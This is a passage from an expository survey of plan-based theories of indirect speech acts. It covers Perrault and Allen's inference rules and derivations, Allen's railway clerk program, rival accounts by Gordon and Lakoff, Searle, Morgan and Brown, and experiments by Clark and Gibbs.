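If H thinks that S wants H to want the door closed, H may infer that S wants H to want to close it, because closing the door is how H would achieve that goal. EI.3 applies the same inference to what S wants H to recognize. If H thinks that S wants H to recognize that S wants H to want the door closed, H may infer that S also wants H to recognize that S wants H to want to close it. S can therefore leave H to work out the action and still intend H to recognize that S wants H to do it. Each embedding rule has a counterpart for S's planning, so S can plan to communicate one intention by making another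 one plain, if S believes that H will make the connection.

All these rules assume that people make and infer plans in the same way and know this about each other, as the fourth hypothesis states. But this assumption implies only that S could have foreseen H's inference, and people foresee many inferences that they do not intend. A passenger who asks for the gate of the last train to Montreal can foresee that the clerk will suppose the passenger is going there, but may have no interest in telling the clerk so. Perrault and colleagues nevertheless held that H can take any inference based on knowledge shared with S to be one that S intended, which is probably too strong as a general rule.

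The 1980 theory turned this claim into a preference. When H can apply both simple and embedded rules, H should favour inferences at the most deeply nested level, which means attributing an intention to communicate wherever possible. Perrault and Allen called this the level-of-embedding heuristic. It makes some sense in conversation, where people usually choose their words so that others will recognise what they want.

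H should drop this preference and use the simple inferences when the nested ones lead to an unlikely plan. When the parent at the station asks the child "Do you know when the train leaves?", the nested inferences lead to a request that the child tell the parent the departure time. The parent already knows the time, so the third heuristic lowers the rating of this plan, and the child should take the question literally.

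H should also fall back if the nested rules produce several mutually exclusive conclusions. S could not count on H to pick the right one, so S probably did not intend any of them. Perrault and Allen's example is "Do you believe that the train is late?" S may want H to believe it or not to believe it, and H has no reason to favour either, so H should take the remark as a plain question.

Strong expectations can have the same effect. Suppose an employer tells a room of job applicants "I want to know how many people here can write a sort/merge program", and then asks each of them "Can you write a sort/merge?" No one should start writing a program, because the literal question fits the expected plan so well.

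### "Do you know the secret?" in two readings

Perrault and Allen applied both sets of rules to this question. Their derivations are easier to follow with three abbreviations:

- KNOWS = KNOWREF(H, SECRET(x)): H knows the secret.
- SAYIF = INFORMIF(H, S, KNOWS): H tells S whether H knows the secret.
- TELL = INFORMREF(H, S, SECRET(x)): H tells S the secret.

Every line below states something that H believes S wants, so the tables omit the opening B(H, W(S, ...)) from each formula. A formula that still begins with B(H, W(S, ...)) describes something that S wants H to recognize. In the first derivation, H takes S to be asking a yes/no question.

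| Line | Formula | In words | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S.REQUEST(S, H, SAYIF) | S utters the question | observed |
| 2 | B(H, W(S, SAYIF)) | H recognizes that S wants a yes or no | action–effect |
| 3 | REQUEST(S, H, SAYIF) | S requests a yes or no | body–action |
| 4 | W(H, SAYIF) | H wants to answer | action–effect |
| 5 | SAYIF | H answers | want |
| 6 | KNOWIF(S, KNOWS) | S knows whether H knows the secret | action–effect |
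| 7 | KNOWS | H knows the secret | know-positive |
| 8 | TELL | H tells S the secret | precondition–action |
| 9 | KNOWREF(S, SECRET(x)) | S knows the secret | action–effect |

H has recognized the speech act by line 3. The later lines are H's guesses about why S would ask such a question, and they end with S wanting to know the secret. If H then decides to tell S the secret, H is being helpful in the same way as the clerk with the steaks, because S did not mean H to recognize anything after line 3.

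In the second derivation, H takes the question as a request for the secret.

| Line | Formula | In words | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S.REQUEST(S, H, SAYIF) | S utters the question | observed |
| 2 | B(H, W(S, SAYIF)) | H recognizes that S wants a yes or no | action–effect |
| 3 | B(H, W(S, KNOWIF(S, KNOWS))) | H recognizes that S wants to know whether H knows the secret | action–effect, by EI.1 |
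| 4 | B(H, W(S, KNOWS)) | H recognizes that S wants H to know the secret | know-positive, by EI.1 |
| 5 | B(H, W(S, TELL)) | H recognizes that S wants H to tell it | precondition–action, by EI.1 |
| 6 | REQUEST(S, H, TELL) | S requests that H tell the secret | body–action |
| 7 | W(H, TELL) | H wants to tell it | action–effect |
| 8 | TELL | H tells it | want |
| 9 | KNOWREF(S, SECRET(x)) | S knows the secret | action–effect |

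The two derivations differ after line 2. From there H uses the embedded rules and by line 5 reaches the body of a request to tell the secret, so H can recognize that S is making that request. If H then tells the secret, H is doing what S intended H to recognize that S wanted. Both derivations end with the same goal, and H may respond to either with exactly the same words.

Line 4 depends on the know-positive rule. The know-negative rule could also apply there, and would lead to the conclusion that S wants H not to know the secret. S is less likely to want H to recognize this goal, because H's ignorance is not a precondition of anything useful that H could do for S. The goal would be a good guess if S were keeping the secret and feared a leak. S would then already know the secret, so a request to tell it would be pointless and the question would be literal.

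The level-of-embedding heuristic favours the second derivation. So does the third rating heuristic if S already knew that H knows the secret, because the effect at line 6 of the first derivation would already hold. If S did not know, H still tends to hear a request under the theory. Mistaking the question for a request hardly matters if H is willing to tell the secret, because H will tell it under either reading. It matters more when H can't or won't help. Allen and Perrault point out that if H can't give a departure time, H can simply answer a yes/no question, but owes S a reason if S has requested the time.

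Neither derivation covers the use of the question as an offer. To understand the offer, H would have to recognize a conditional action, "If you don't know the secret, I will tell it to you", and Perrault and Allen's operators could not represent conditional actions.

They could now define what it is to perform a speech act, direct or indirect. S performs a speech act by uttering x to H if S intends H to recognize, and to be able to recognize, both of the following:

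1. The utterance x is an instance of a certain surface act.
2. S intended H to infer, using the plan inference rules and their heuristics, from S's having performed that surface act that S wants to achieve the effects of the speech act.

The second clause separates the two derivations. S has requested the secret only if S intended H to work out that S wanted H to reveal it. The definition also allows S to perform several speech acts with one sentence, so a speaker who says "I want you to open the door" may be both informing H of a wish and making a request. H does not have to understand the request. If a loudspeaker drowns out a passenger's question, the passenger has still made a request by this definition, although "tried to make a request" would be more natural.

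### The railway clerk program

Allen wrote the railway clerk program for his 1979 dissertation. The program played the part of H and helped passengers board and meet trains. It parsed simple English sentences and produced the speech acts it had recognized, together with their contents. The parser had to supply only a literal meaning, because the plan rules inferred the rest. According to Perrault and Allen, the program could handle all the examples in their paper. They refer readers to the dissertation and to their other 1980 article, *Analyzing Intention in Utterances*, for a fuller account of the inference process.

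The program decided what to say by looking for obstacles in the passenger's plan, which were goals the passenger could not easily achieve without help. Allen and Perrault give the example of "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" and the answer "Yes, at 3:15." The speaker does not know whether the hearer knows the time, and "yes" removes that obstacle. The speaker also does not know the time, and "at 3:15" removes that one. If the speaker already knew that the hearer had the information, only the second obstacle would remain.

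H may also find obstacles that S has not mentioned. In an example from Perrault and colleagues, a passenger asks when the next train to Montreal leaves, and the clerk says "At 6:15 at Gate 7." The passenger did not ask for the gate, but needs it to board the train. In another of their examples, a driver asks H for the nearest service station. If the station is closed, "Two blocks east" is misleading unless H adds that it is closed, and then the directions are unnecessary. H can see this only by inferring that the driver wants to use the station.

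Expectations help with incomplete sentences as well. A passenger says only "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" One way to handle this would be to restore a full sentence, but there is no obvious way to tell which one. Allen's method leaves gaps in the literal meaning and fills them while inferring the plan:

1. The clerk takes the words as a request for something about a train to Windsor, with 3:15 as either an arrival or a departure time.
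2. The clerk expects passengers to want either to board a departing train or to meet an arriving one.
3. The station is in Toronto, so any train with another destination is a departing train. The passenger therefore wants to board the 3:15 to Windsor.
4. To board it, the passenger needs to know the time and the gate. The passenger has just mentioned the time but probably does not know the gate.
5. The clerk says "Gate 8."

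Sometimes the clerk's expectations do not determine which plan the passenger has. If a passenger asks "When is the Windsor train?", the train could be going to Windsor or coming from it. The clerk then makes it a goal to find out which, and plans a question as any speaker would: "The train to Windsor?" When the passenger says "Yes", the clerk goes back to the original inference and answers "3:15." The same method covers both understanding and asking for clarification. Perrault and colleagues described these cases in 1978, when Allen had designed the algorithms for them but was still writing the program.

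The method works well at a station because passengers want few things there. Perrault and colleagues limited their work to conversations in which two people cooperate on a single task, and said they could not easily extend it beyond a few exchanges until they understood how people change the subject. They also gave an example they did not know how to handle, in which a secretary tells a shady businessman that the tax authorities are on the phone and he replies "I'm not here." His intention is obvious, but the secretary would have to infer it from a literal meaning that is plainly false.

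## Deriving indirect requests and indirect statements

S can request the salt without using an imperative by saying "I want you to pass the salt", "I want the salt", "Do you have the salt?", "Is the salt near you?", "Can you pass the salt?" or, with the right hearer, "John asked me to ask you to pass the salt." Perrault and Allen set out to derive all six as requests from the rules that explain "Do you know the secret?" Linguists and philosophers had each already offered an influential explanation of such sentences. Perrault and Allen rejected the linguists' explanation and described their own theory as a development of the philosophers'.

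### Two earlier explanations

The linguists' explanation comes from Gordon and Lakoff (1971), in *Conversational postulates*. They started from what has to hold for S to be sincere in requesting that H do something:

1. S wants H to do it.
2. S believes that H can do it.
3. S believes that H is willing to do it.
4. S believes that H will not do it unless asked.

Gordon and Lakoff called the first condition speaker-based, because it is about S's own state of mind, and the others hearer-based. Their rule is that S can convey a request by asserting a speaker-based condition or by questioning a hearer-based one. "I want you to pass the salt" asserts the first condition, and "Can you pass the salt?" questions the second. "Do you want to pass the salt?" and "Will you pass the salt?" question the other two. They wrote these regularities as "conversational postulates", which connect the logical form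 of the literal sentence to the logical form of the request.

The rule is short and covers a lot. However, Brown (1980), in *Characterizing Indirect Speech Acts*, pointed out that the conditions leave out obligation and that the rule gives little guidance about acts other than requests. Morgan (1977), in *Conversational Postulates Revisited*, objected that Gordon and Lakoff treated the step from question to request as an entailment, which holds without exception. But a physiotherapist can ask a patient "Can you pass the salt?" and want only an answer.

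Perrault and Allen mainly objected that the postulates tie one form of words directly to another without giving a reason. "Is the salt near you?" does not question any of the four conditions, so it would need its own postulate, and so would the sentence about John. They thought adding more postulates was the wrong approach.

The philosophers' explanation comes from Searle's 1975 paper, later reprinted as *Indirect speech acts* (1979). Searle considered speakers who mean what they say and also something more. For example, someone who says "I want you to do it" makes a request by making a statement. Searle called the request the primary act and the statement the secondary one. The hearer, H, infers the primary act from the secondary one, using knowledge shared with the speaker, S, and the assumption that S is cooperating.

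Sadock, in *Speech Acts*, spells out how a hearer H might work out what a speaker S means by "Can you pass the salt?" H notices that S has asked about an ability that H obviously has. If S is being cooperative, S must mean more than the question. Being able to pass the salt is a prerequisite for passing it. The two of them are at dinner, people often like salt on their food, and S can't reach it. H concludes that S is requesting the salt.

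Searle did not have to claim that H goes through these steps one after another. Clark (1979) notes in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* that the literal meaning can be logically prior to the indirect one without occurring to H first. Clark also reports a study in which Munro asked 61 students in Los Angeles whether they could say what time it was. Of these, 31 answered both the question and the request, as in "Yes, I can. It's six." Their replies fit Searle's view that S performs two acts.

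Searle's account explains why the question and the request are connected, but it leaves much to H's good sense. H concludes that S means something more, and then has to work out what from a collection of facts about dinner. Perrault and Allen replaced this part of the account with explicit rules.

### Asking for the salt

The derivations need two more operators:

PASS(a, b, x): agent a passes x to b
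- Precondition: HAVE(a, x)
- Effect: HAVE(b, x)

REACH(a, x): agent a reaches x
- Precondition: NEAR(a, x)
- Effect: HAVE(a, x)

Both also have the usual want precondition. Below, PASS on its own is short for PASS(H, S, SALT), the action of H passing the salt to S. As before, each line is something H believes S wants, and the tables omit the opening B(H, W(S, ...)).

The direct request "Pass the salt" takes two steps. The action–effect rule takes H from the surface act to B(H, W(S, PASS)), and the body–action rule takes H from there to REQUEST(S, H, PASS). An indirect request has to reach the same formula by a longer route. For "I want you to pass the salt" the route is this:

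| Line | Formula | In words | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S.INFORM(S, H, W(S, PASS)) | S states a wish | observed |
| 2 | B(H, W(S, B(H, W(S, PASS)))) | H recognizes that S wants H to believe that S has this wish | action–effect |
| 3 | B(H, W(S, CAUSE TO WANT(S, H, PASS))) | H recognizes that S wants to make H want to pass the salt | precondition–action, by EI.1 |
| 4 | B(H, W(S, W(H, PASS))) | H recognizes that S wants H to want to pass it | action–effect, by EI.1 |
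| 5 | B(H, W(S, PASS)) | H recognizes that S wants H to pass it | want, by EI.1 |
| 6 | REQUEST(S, H, PASS) | S requests the salt | body–action |

Line 3 follows because H's belief about S's wish is the precondition of CAUSE TO WANT. H could also apply the body–action rule at line 2 and conclude that S is informing H of a wish, which may be true, but the preference for deeply nested inferences leads H to continue to the request. The derivation makes explicit each step in what Searle describes as a request made by way of a statement.

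"I want the salt" is harder to derive because S does not mention any action by H. The derivation again goes through CAUSE TO WANT, but it leads to S wanting H to want S to have the salt. Rule EI.3 then lets H plan on S's behalf. Passing the salt has the effect that S has it, so S must want H to recognize that S wants H to want to pass it. Perrault and Allen say S can count on this because passing the salt is the obvious way to achieve the goal.

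For "Do you have the salt?", suppose that H has the salt and that both of them know it.

| Line | Formula | In words | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S.REQUEST(S, H, INFORMIF(H, S, HAVE(H, SALT))) | S utters the question | observed |
| 2 | B(H, W(S, INFORMIF(H, S, HAVE(H, SALT)))) | H recognizes that S wants a yes or no | action–effect |
| 3 | B(H, W(S, KNOWIF(S, HAVE(H, SALT)))) | H recognizes that S wants to know whether H has the salt | action–effect, by EI.1 |
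| 4 | B(H, W(S, HAVE(H, SALT))) | H recognizes that S wants H to have it | know-positive, by EI.1 |
| 5 | B(H, W(S, PASS)) | H recognizes that S wants H to pass it | precondition–action, by EI.1 |
| 6 | REQUEST(S, H, PASS) | S requests the salt | body–action |

The literal reading is implausible because S can already see who has the salt and would learn nothing from an answer. "Can you pass the salt?" and "Do you want to pass the salt?" work the same way. S asks about H's ability or willingness, both preconditions of PASS.

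This explains why Gordon and Lakoff's hearer-based conditions are good things to ask about. They must hold before H can act, so a question about them suggests to H which action S has in mind.

"Can you reach the salt?" starts with the same three lines, except that S asks whether H can reach the salt. The rest of the derivation, still at the nested level, is:

4. S wants H to be able to reach the salt (know-positive).
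5. S wants H to reach it (precondition–action).
6. S wants H to have it (action–effect).
7. S wants H to pass it (precondition–action).
8. S requests that H pass it (body–action).

"Is the salt near you?" joins this chain at step 5, because being near the salt is the precondition of reaching it. Perrault and Allen assume for all these examples that H already has the salt, but that can't be right here. If H were holding it, the effect of reaching for it would already be true, and the third rating heuristic would lower the plan's rating. The example makes sense if the salt is on the table, closer to H than to S.

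### Questions that cannot be requests

Gordon and Lakoff's rule allows S to question only conditions about the hearer, H. It therefore correctly excludes "Do I want the salt?" and "Does he want to pass the salt?" as ways of requesting salt from H, but it does not explain why S is restricted to those conditions. According to Perrault and Allen, Gordon and Lakoff agreed that a theory should explain this.

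"Does he want to pass the salt?" is an acceptable question, but its answer would not help S get the salt from H. By the know-positive and want rules, H can infer that S wants a third person to pass it. This does not make the question a REQUEST to H, because a REQUEST to H must be for an action by H.

"Do I want the salt?" fails as a question, since S can't find out what S wants by asking H. H can't derive a request from it either. The know-positive rule lets H infer only that S wants to want the salt, and S's wanting the salt is not a precondition of H's passing it.

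The explanation works less well for "Do I want you to pass the salt?", which Perrault and Allen also say cannot be a request. Their 1980 definitions make S's wanting the action a precondition of REQUEST, so H could go from "S wants to want me to pass the salt" to "S wants to request it", and from there to a request in the ordinary way. The pointlessness of the literal question doesn't explain the difference, because "Do you have the salt?" was also pointless as a literal question, and there that counted in favour of the indirect reading.

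Ruling out sentences that are pointless as literal questions in every situation would not help either. Perrault and Allen's own example "May I remind you to take out the garbage?" is such a sentence, because H has been reminded as soon as H understands it, yet it works well as a reminder. The theory seems to need a further restriction, which they do not supply.

Plan-based theories better explain a parallel between requests and statements. S can tell H that P by saying "I want you to know that P", just as S can request an action by saying "I want you to do it". In both cases S informs H that S wants the act's intended effect, which is for H to know P or to do the action. S can't do either by asking about S's own wishes, as in "Do I want you to do it?"

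### "Do you know that the train is late?"

Questions can also serve as statements. Someone who says "Do you know that the train is late?" is usually telling H that it is. "Do you believe that the train is late?" does not normally tell H this, and "Do you know whether the train is late?" asks H for the information. The three sentences are a good test of the rules because they are so alike.

Let P be "the train is late". The first question leads by the usual steps to S's wanting H to recognize that S wants to know whether H knows that P. The know-positive rule then gives:

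B(H, W(S, KNOW(H, P)))

This is exactly the body of INFORM(S, H, P), so the body–action rule makes the utterance a statement that the train is late.

H must also consider the know-negative rule, by which S wants H not to know that P. Perrault and Allen read "H does not know that P" as P ∧ ¬B(H, P), so on this branch S wants the train to be late and H not to believe it. S would have to pursue this goal by getting H to recognize it, a very strange way to keep H from thinking that the train is late. The formula also conflicts with what S would want either in telling H that the train is late or in telling H that it is not. No speech act follows from this branch, so H can drop it, which leaves the know-positive conclusion as the only one S could have intended.

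H might still wonder whether S is asking to be told that the train is late (P), since knowing P is a precondition of telling S. But S can believe that H knows P, or that H doesn't, only if S already believes P. S would then be requesting information S already had, and the third heuristic counts against that interpretation.

With "believe", H cannot eliminate either branch, because "H does not believe that P" leaves open whether the train is late. H therefore interprets the question literally.

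| Question | Know-positive: S wants... | Know-negative: S wants... | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you know that the train is late? | H to know that it is late, which is the body of INFORM | it to be late and H not to believe it, which is self-defeating | S tells H that it is late |
| Do you believe that the train is late? | H to believe that it is late | H not to believe that it is late, which is just as likely | a plain question |
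| Do you know whether the train is late? | H to know whether it is late, so that H can tell S | H not to know, which is no use to S | S asks H to say whether it is late |

This is the best result in the paper, because the same rules give three different results for sentences that differ by only a word or two. But it depends on the special reading of "does not know", since the know-negative goal would not be self-defeating if the phrase were a plain denial of KNOW.

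### "John asked me to ask you to leave"

Perrault and Allen find at least three ways to take this sentence:

- S is only reporting what John did.
- S is telling H that John wants H to leave.
- S is asking H to leave, and giving John's request as the reason.

H may conclude in all three cases that S would like H to leave. S has made a request only in the last case, because that is the only one in which S intends H to recognize this.

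The report is the easiest to derive. S's surface act is an S.INFORM that John requested that S ask H to leave, and the body–action rule makes it an INFORM with the same content.

For the other two readings, H has to draw conclusions from the fact that John made the request, and none of the six inference rules allows this. Perrault and Allen therefore add a new one. If S wants H to believe Q, S may also want H to believe P, provided that H thinks S expects H to see that Q implies P:

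B(H, W(S, B(H, Q))) → B(H, W(S, B(H, P))), if B(H, B(S, B(H, Q → P)))

The implications come from two axioms about actions. If someone has performed an action, its preconditions held beforehand, and its effects held afterwards.

John made the request, so by the axiom about preconditions he wanted to make it. Applying the action–effect and want rules to John's plan shows that he wanted S to ask H to leave, and applying them again shows that he wanted H to leave. S has let H see all this, so S has informed H of John's wish for H to leave. H could have stopped earlier, for example at the conclusion that S is telling H that John wants S to ask H to leave. Perrault and Allen continued the derivation because each further inference was so direct.

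The axiom about effects leads to S's own request:

1. John's request achieved its effect, so S now wants to ask H to leave (the new rule).
2. S therefore wants H to want to leave (action–effect), and wants H to leave (want).
3. S wants H to believe this, and H's believing it is the body of a request, so S wants H to recognize that S wants to make one (body–action).
4. By the action–effect and want rules again, S wants H to recognize that S wants H to leave.
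5. S requests that H leave (body–action).

Step 1 is doubtful because it assumes that requests succeed, which already fitted badly with the possibility of refusal. S could add "but I'd like you to stay" without contradiction. A better reason for hearing a request might be that people who pass on a request without comment usually support it, but this is a fact about messengers and doesn't follow from the definition of REQUEST.

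The general heuristics favour the more deeply nested inferences over the bare report, but H needs to know something about John and S to choose between the other two readings. If John owns the house and S is a guest who has been enjoying H's company, S is probably passing on John's wish. If S is John's doorman, S is probably asking H to leave.

### General rules and added ones

Allen and Perrault claimed to account for all these forms with only a few mechanisms that a theory would need anyway. This is largely true of the salt example. The operators for passing and reaching describe actions, not language, and the inference rules are the planning rules in reverse. Because questions are requests to inform, the same rules also cover requests for information. A passenger can say "Tell me when the train leaves", "I want to know when it leaves", "Can you tell me when it leaves?" or "Will you tell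 me when it leaves?", and the theory doesn't need a new postulate for each.

However, every question in these examples that serves as a request or a statement depends on the know-positive rule, and H always needs a reason to prefer it to the know-negative rule. Perrault and Allen find a good reason each time, but they find it by looking at the particular case.

They needed a new rule for the sentence about John, and they said that nobody had investigated how many such rules the common forms would require. Hints probably require many. Sadock observes that "It's cold in here" may lead a hearer to close a window, light a fire or fetch a blanket. To interpret it as a request to close the window, H has to know that people dislike being cold and that an open window lets in cold air. H also needs some reason to think that S meant the window and not the blanket.

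The rules also derive a request from "Are you able to reach the salt?", just as they do from "Can you reach the salt?", though only the second normally conveys one. Perrault and Allen derive only requests and statements. They mention "Did you see the bear behind you?" as a warning and "Would I miss your party?" as a promise but derive neither. Deriving promises would require a notion of obligation, which the theory leaves out.

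Brown thought that obligation mattered for requests too, and counted S's belief that H is obliged to take responsibility for the action as one of their preconditions. A bank teller's job, for instance, obliges them to make change for customers. Obligation seems to be why "You're supposed to take out the garbage" works as a request, which belief and want alone do not explain. Brown also doubted that any single method of processing could handle every indirect form, because some are fixed expressions and others are almost freely invented. Perrault and Allen partly agreed, and expected an efficient program to take short cuts through many of their inference chains, though probably not for a sentence as unusual as the one about John.

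## Inference or convention in indirect requests

Sentences with the same literal meaning do not all work equally well as requests, as they would if hearers worked out indirect requests only from the speaker's plan. "Are you able to reach the salt?" is not normally a request, although the rules derive one from it exactly as they do from "Can you reach the salt?" Perrault and Allen raised this objection themselves and added a third sentence, even less likely to work as a request, that begins "I hereby ask you to tell me" and asks about the same ability.

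Perrault and Allen suggested that S may want H to reach the salt in all three cases, but that only a speaker who says "Can you...?" wants H to recognize this. With the other two sentences, H's nested inferences should stop soon after H recognizes the literal question, but nothing in the theory stops them. The heuristics rate a plan by whether it makes sense given what S and H believe, and the plan is the same whichever words S uses. Perrault and Allen saw no obvious way to stop the inferences without making the heuristics sensitive to syntax. This was awkward because they had said that one difference between their inference rules and Gordon and Lakoff's postulates was that their rules did not depend on the language used.

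Indirect requests differ between languages. Allen and Hinkelman, in *Using Structural Constraints for Speech Act Interpretation* (1989), cite Searle's report that the literal Czech translation of "Can you open the door?" can't readily be used as a request. Hebrew speakers commonly ask for things with a sentence that means "You want to hang up my coat", which is at best a flawed request in English. Czech and Hebrew speakers presumably plan much as English speakers do, so planning alone can't explain these differences.

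The word "please" is also hard to explain in terms of plans. Sadock observed that it can open a sentence only if the sentence conveys a request. "Please, it's cold in here" is fine, but "Please, do you know that James is in town?" is odd because the speaker is giving information. According to Sadock, "please" can end a sentence only if the sentence is also literally a request, counting questions as requests. "Can you close the window, please?" is therefore acceptable and "It's cold in here, please" is not. Perrault and Allen's theory distinguishes the literal act from the indirect one but has no way to connect either to the position of a word, and they listed these facts as unsolved.

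Sadock's condition on final "please" is probably too strict, since Allen and Hinkelman's example "I need the door opened, please" is a statement and sounds natural. But a "please" in either position can change how H takes a sentence. "Can you speak Spanish?" is usually a question, but adding "please" at the end makes it a request.

An employer who asks job applicants "Can you write a sort/merge?" is not requesting a program, so wording alone does not determine whether an utterance is a request. A satisfactory theory has to explain why "Can you...?" usually conveys a request and why it sometimes doesn't.

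### Idioms, frozen forms and short cuts

One test for such a theory is the reply "Yes, here it is". H seems to answer the question with "yes" and grant the request with "here it is".

Sadock proposed that "Can you reach the salt?" is an idiom that directly expresses a request, while "Are you able to reach the salt?" is primarily a yes/no question. This accounts for the difference between the two sentences but, as Brown objected, it doesn't explain why H can answer "Yes" to the first. The literal meaning of an idiom plays no part in the conversation, so when someone says that a man has kicked the bucket, nobody asks which bucket. The idiom theory also doesn't explain how the job applicants could choose the literal meaning.

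"Yes" is weaker evidence than it seems that H is answering a literal question, because H can also say "Yes, here it is" after "Please pass me the salt", which isn't a question. There, "yes" only expresses agreement. Replies that repeat or deny the literal content are better evidence. Examples are "Yes, I can. It's six", the kind of answer that half of Munro's students gave, and "No, I can't reach it". The idiom theory can't explain these replies.

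Brown's alternative was the frozen form, which links a certain wording directly to a request, so that H does not have to go through the literal act. It also points to the ordinary rule that connects a question about ability with a request, and H can use that rule to answer the literal question. This accounts for "Yes, I can" as well as "Yes, here it is". The drawback is that someone has to list the frozen forms. Brown (1979), in *Toward a Computational Theory of Indirect Speech Acts*, gives seventeen ways to ask a person to write a program, from "Write a program" to "I would like a program", and says the list is incomplete. Even a full list of the frozen forms would not explain why English speakers settled on "Can you...?" and not "Are you able to...?".

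Morgan's *Two types of convention in indirect speech acts* (1978) distinguishes conventions of language, which give sentences their literal meanings, from conventions of usage, which govern what people use those sentences for. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally only a question about ability, but English speakers have a convention of using these words to make a request. The hearer could work out the request as an implicature but doesn't need to, because the implicature has become attached to the expression. This is usually called a short-circuited implicature.

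Morgan's account does well on the test. S really has asked a question, so H can answer it. "Are you able to...?" has the same literal meaning as "Can you...?" but no such convention, and Czech speakers can have different conventions from English speakers. The implicature also gives the convention a point, since S has a good reason to ask about ability before making a request. *Natural Conventions and Indirect Speech Acts* (Simons and Zollman 2019) analyses English indirect requests as "natural conventions" within David Lewis's account of convention.

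In *Speech Acts and Rationality* (1985), Cohen and Levesque model short-circuiting in a planning theory by treating it like the use of a lemma in mathematics, which can be applied without repeating its proof. An agent who has once reasoned from "Can you do X?" to a request can store the result together with the conditions under which the reasoning holds. On hearing the words again, the agent checks the conditions and, if they hold, goes straight to the conclusion. If they fail, the agent tries less comprehensive lemmas and finally reasons from first principles. These lemmas are beliefs of individual agents and need not be shared, so speakers of different languages, or two speakers of English, can have different ones.

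A lemma makes understanding faster without ruling anything out. An H who has no lemma for "Are you able to reach the salt?" still infers the request from first principles. H can also reach the request on Morgan's account, if the implicature can be calculated in the ordinary way. On both accounts, then, the two sentences differ only in how easily they convey the request. That seems about right for this pair. A diner sitting beside the salt who hears "Are you able to reach the salt?" will probably pass it, while finding the question a little strange. The explanation is less convincing for the sentence that begins "I hereby ask you to tell me", which seems to exclude the request altogether.

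### Cues from the wording

The railway clerk program rested on the assumption that the grammar of a sentence determines a single literal act, from which H infers everything else. By 1989 Allen no longer accepted this. In *Two Constraints on Speech Act Ambiguity* (1989), Elizabeth Hinkelman and Allen replace the literal act with a set of possible acts. In their account, H first uses the wording to find possible interpretations, then chooses among them by reasoning about plans.

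For the first stage they wrote rules that match features of a sentence. Each rule lists the acts that the feature suggests and the acts that it permits:

- A yes/no question suggests a question but permits any speech act.
- A yes/no question with the subject "you", one of the verbs "can", "could", "will", "would" or "might", and a verb of action suggests a request but permits any speech act.
- "Please" permits only directives, which are attempts to get H to do something. Allen and Hinkelman's version also excludes commands.
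- "Hereby" permits only the act that the sentence names.

Hinkelman and Allen checked the "please" rule against 43 million words of Associated Press news stories, which contained several hundred uses of the word.

H applies every rule that fits and keeps the combinations that are consistent. "Can you lift that rock?" matches the rules for yes/no questions and for "can you". A question and a request are different acts, so H can't combine them, but each is compatible with "any speech act". H therefore has a question, a request and an open third possibility. Allen and Hinkelman's results for several ways of mentioning the rock are:

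| Sentence | Acts that H considers first | Other acts still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Can you lift that rock? | a question about H's ability; a request to lift it | any |
| Can you lift that rock, please? | a request to lift it | any directive except a command |
| Are you able to lift that rock? | a question about H's ability | any |
| Tell me whether you are able to lift that rock. | a question about H's ability | roughly, the directives |
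| I hereby request that you tell me whether... (ending as in the row above) | a question about H's ability | none |

In the second stage, H drops or marks down implausible acts. The checks are much the same as Perrault and Allen's heuristics, but H applies them only to a short list of candidates. For example, "I quit!" may be a resignation or a piece of news, but it can't be a resignation if S says it to a friend who isn't S's employer. H needs full plan inference only if no candidate remains, or if several remain and the difference matters.

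Hinkelman and Allen's account handles the job interview correctly, because "Can you write a sort/merge?" suggests both a question and a request, and the employer's known purpose favours the question. The account also uses inference where no rule about wording could help. "Did the dryer stop?" and "The mailman came" can both be requests, but the hearer has to know about laundry and letters to see what the speaker wants done. The hearer can understand "Can you...?" through either a rule about wording or inference, and Hinkelman and Allen thought this redundancy was a strength.

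The theory also explains many replies that respond to both the question and the request. Hinkelman and Allen imagine students asking a teacher "Do you have our grades yet?" The teacher may say "No, not yet" or hand over a paper with "Sure, here's your paper", but a teacher who says only "Yes" or "No" ignores the request. The theory does less well with a request for salt at the dinner table. If everyone can see that H can reach the salt, H discards the question at the second stage. "Yes, here it is" must then be an acceptance of the request, and the theory cannot explain "Yes, I can".

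Allen and Hinkelman's treatment of "Tell me whether you are able to lift that rock" also has a gap. They say that their theory, unlike Perrault and Allen's, does not allow this to be a request to lift the rock. But the imperative permits directives, and a request to lift the rock is a directive. To exclude it, they would need a further restriction on the content of the request, and they give none.

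Still, this account covers the widest range of sentences of the five. Its rules are partly arbitrary, as the Czech and Hebrew examples suggest they should be, and on this account planning motivates many of them. The plan-based theory then explains why such conventions are useful and how hearers cope without them, but no longer how H understands an ordinary "Can you...?".

### How adults and children respond

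The psychologist Herbert Clark tested how people respond to indirect requests. In five experiments, 950 local merchants received phone calls asking for ordinary information, such as what time they closed.

Clark studied when people respond to the literal meaning of an indirect request as well as to the request itself. On Clark's account, S may intend the literal meaning seriously or only as a formality. "Do you know the time?" is a serious question because H may not know, so it invites "Yes, I do. It's six." In "Could you tell me the time?" the question is a formality, and "It's six" is enough. In support of this distinction, the merchants were more likely to respond to the literal question when the wording was unusual, as in "Are you able to tell me...?", than when it was standard, as in "Can you tell me...?". Clark concluded that hearers consider several things, including how conventional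 the wording is, whether it contains a marker such as "please", and what they think the speaker's plans and goals are.

These results fit a mixture of convention and inference better than either alone. But politeness affects what merchants choose to say in reply, so their replies do not show whether they considered the literal question before recognizing the request.

Raymond Gibbs measured reading times to test whether people work out the literal meaning of an indirect request before they understand the request. In an experiment published in 1979, participants read short stories one line at a time. Some stories ended with a sentence such as "Must you open the window?", which was a real question in one story and a request to leave the window shut in another. People took longer to understand the request than the question when they read the sentence without a story, but not when they read it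 with one. In later experiments, participants who had read "Can't you be friendly?" as a request were quicker to process a sentence that stated the request, but not one that stated the literal question. This suggests that they had not worked out the literal meaning first.

Hinkelman and Allen drew a strong conclusion from Gibbs's work, that no psychologically plausible model can derive idiomatic meanings from literal ones. The results do count against the claim that a hearer works through eight lines of inference to understand a request for the salt. They don't refute Perrault and Allen, who offered a theory of competence and expected an efficient system to take short cuts. The results also don't show that plans are irrelevant, because Gibbs's stories gave readers information from which they could infer a plan.

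Gibbs's explanation of conventional forms resembles a plan-based one. According to *Simple and Complex Speech Acts* (Bara, Bosco and Bucciarelli, 1999), Gibbs held that speakers use an indirect request when they think something might prevent the hearer from complying. A speaker who doesn't know whether the hearer has an item asks "Do you have...?", and the hearer understands this conventional form by a habitual short cut. On this view, the form is conventional for a particular kind of obstacle, and the obstacles are unmet preconditions of a plan.

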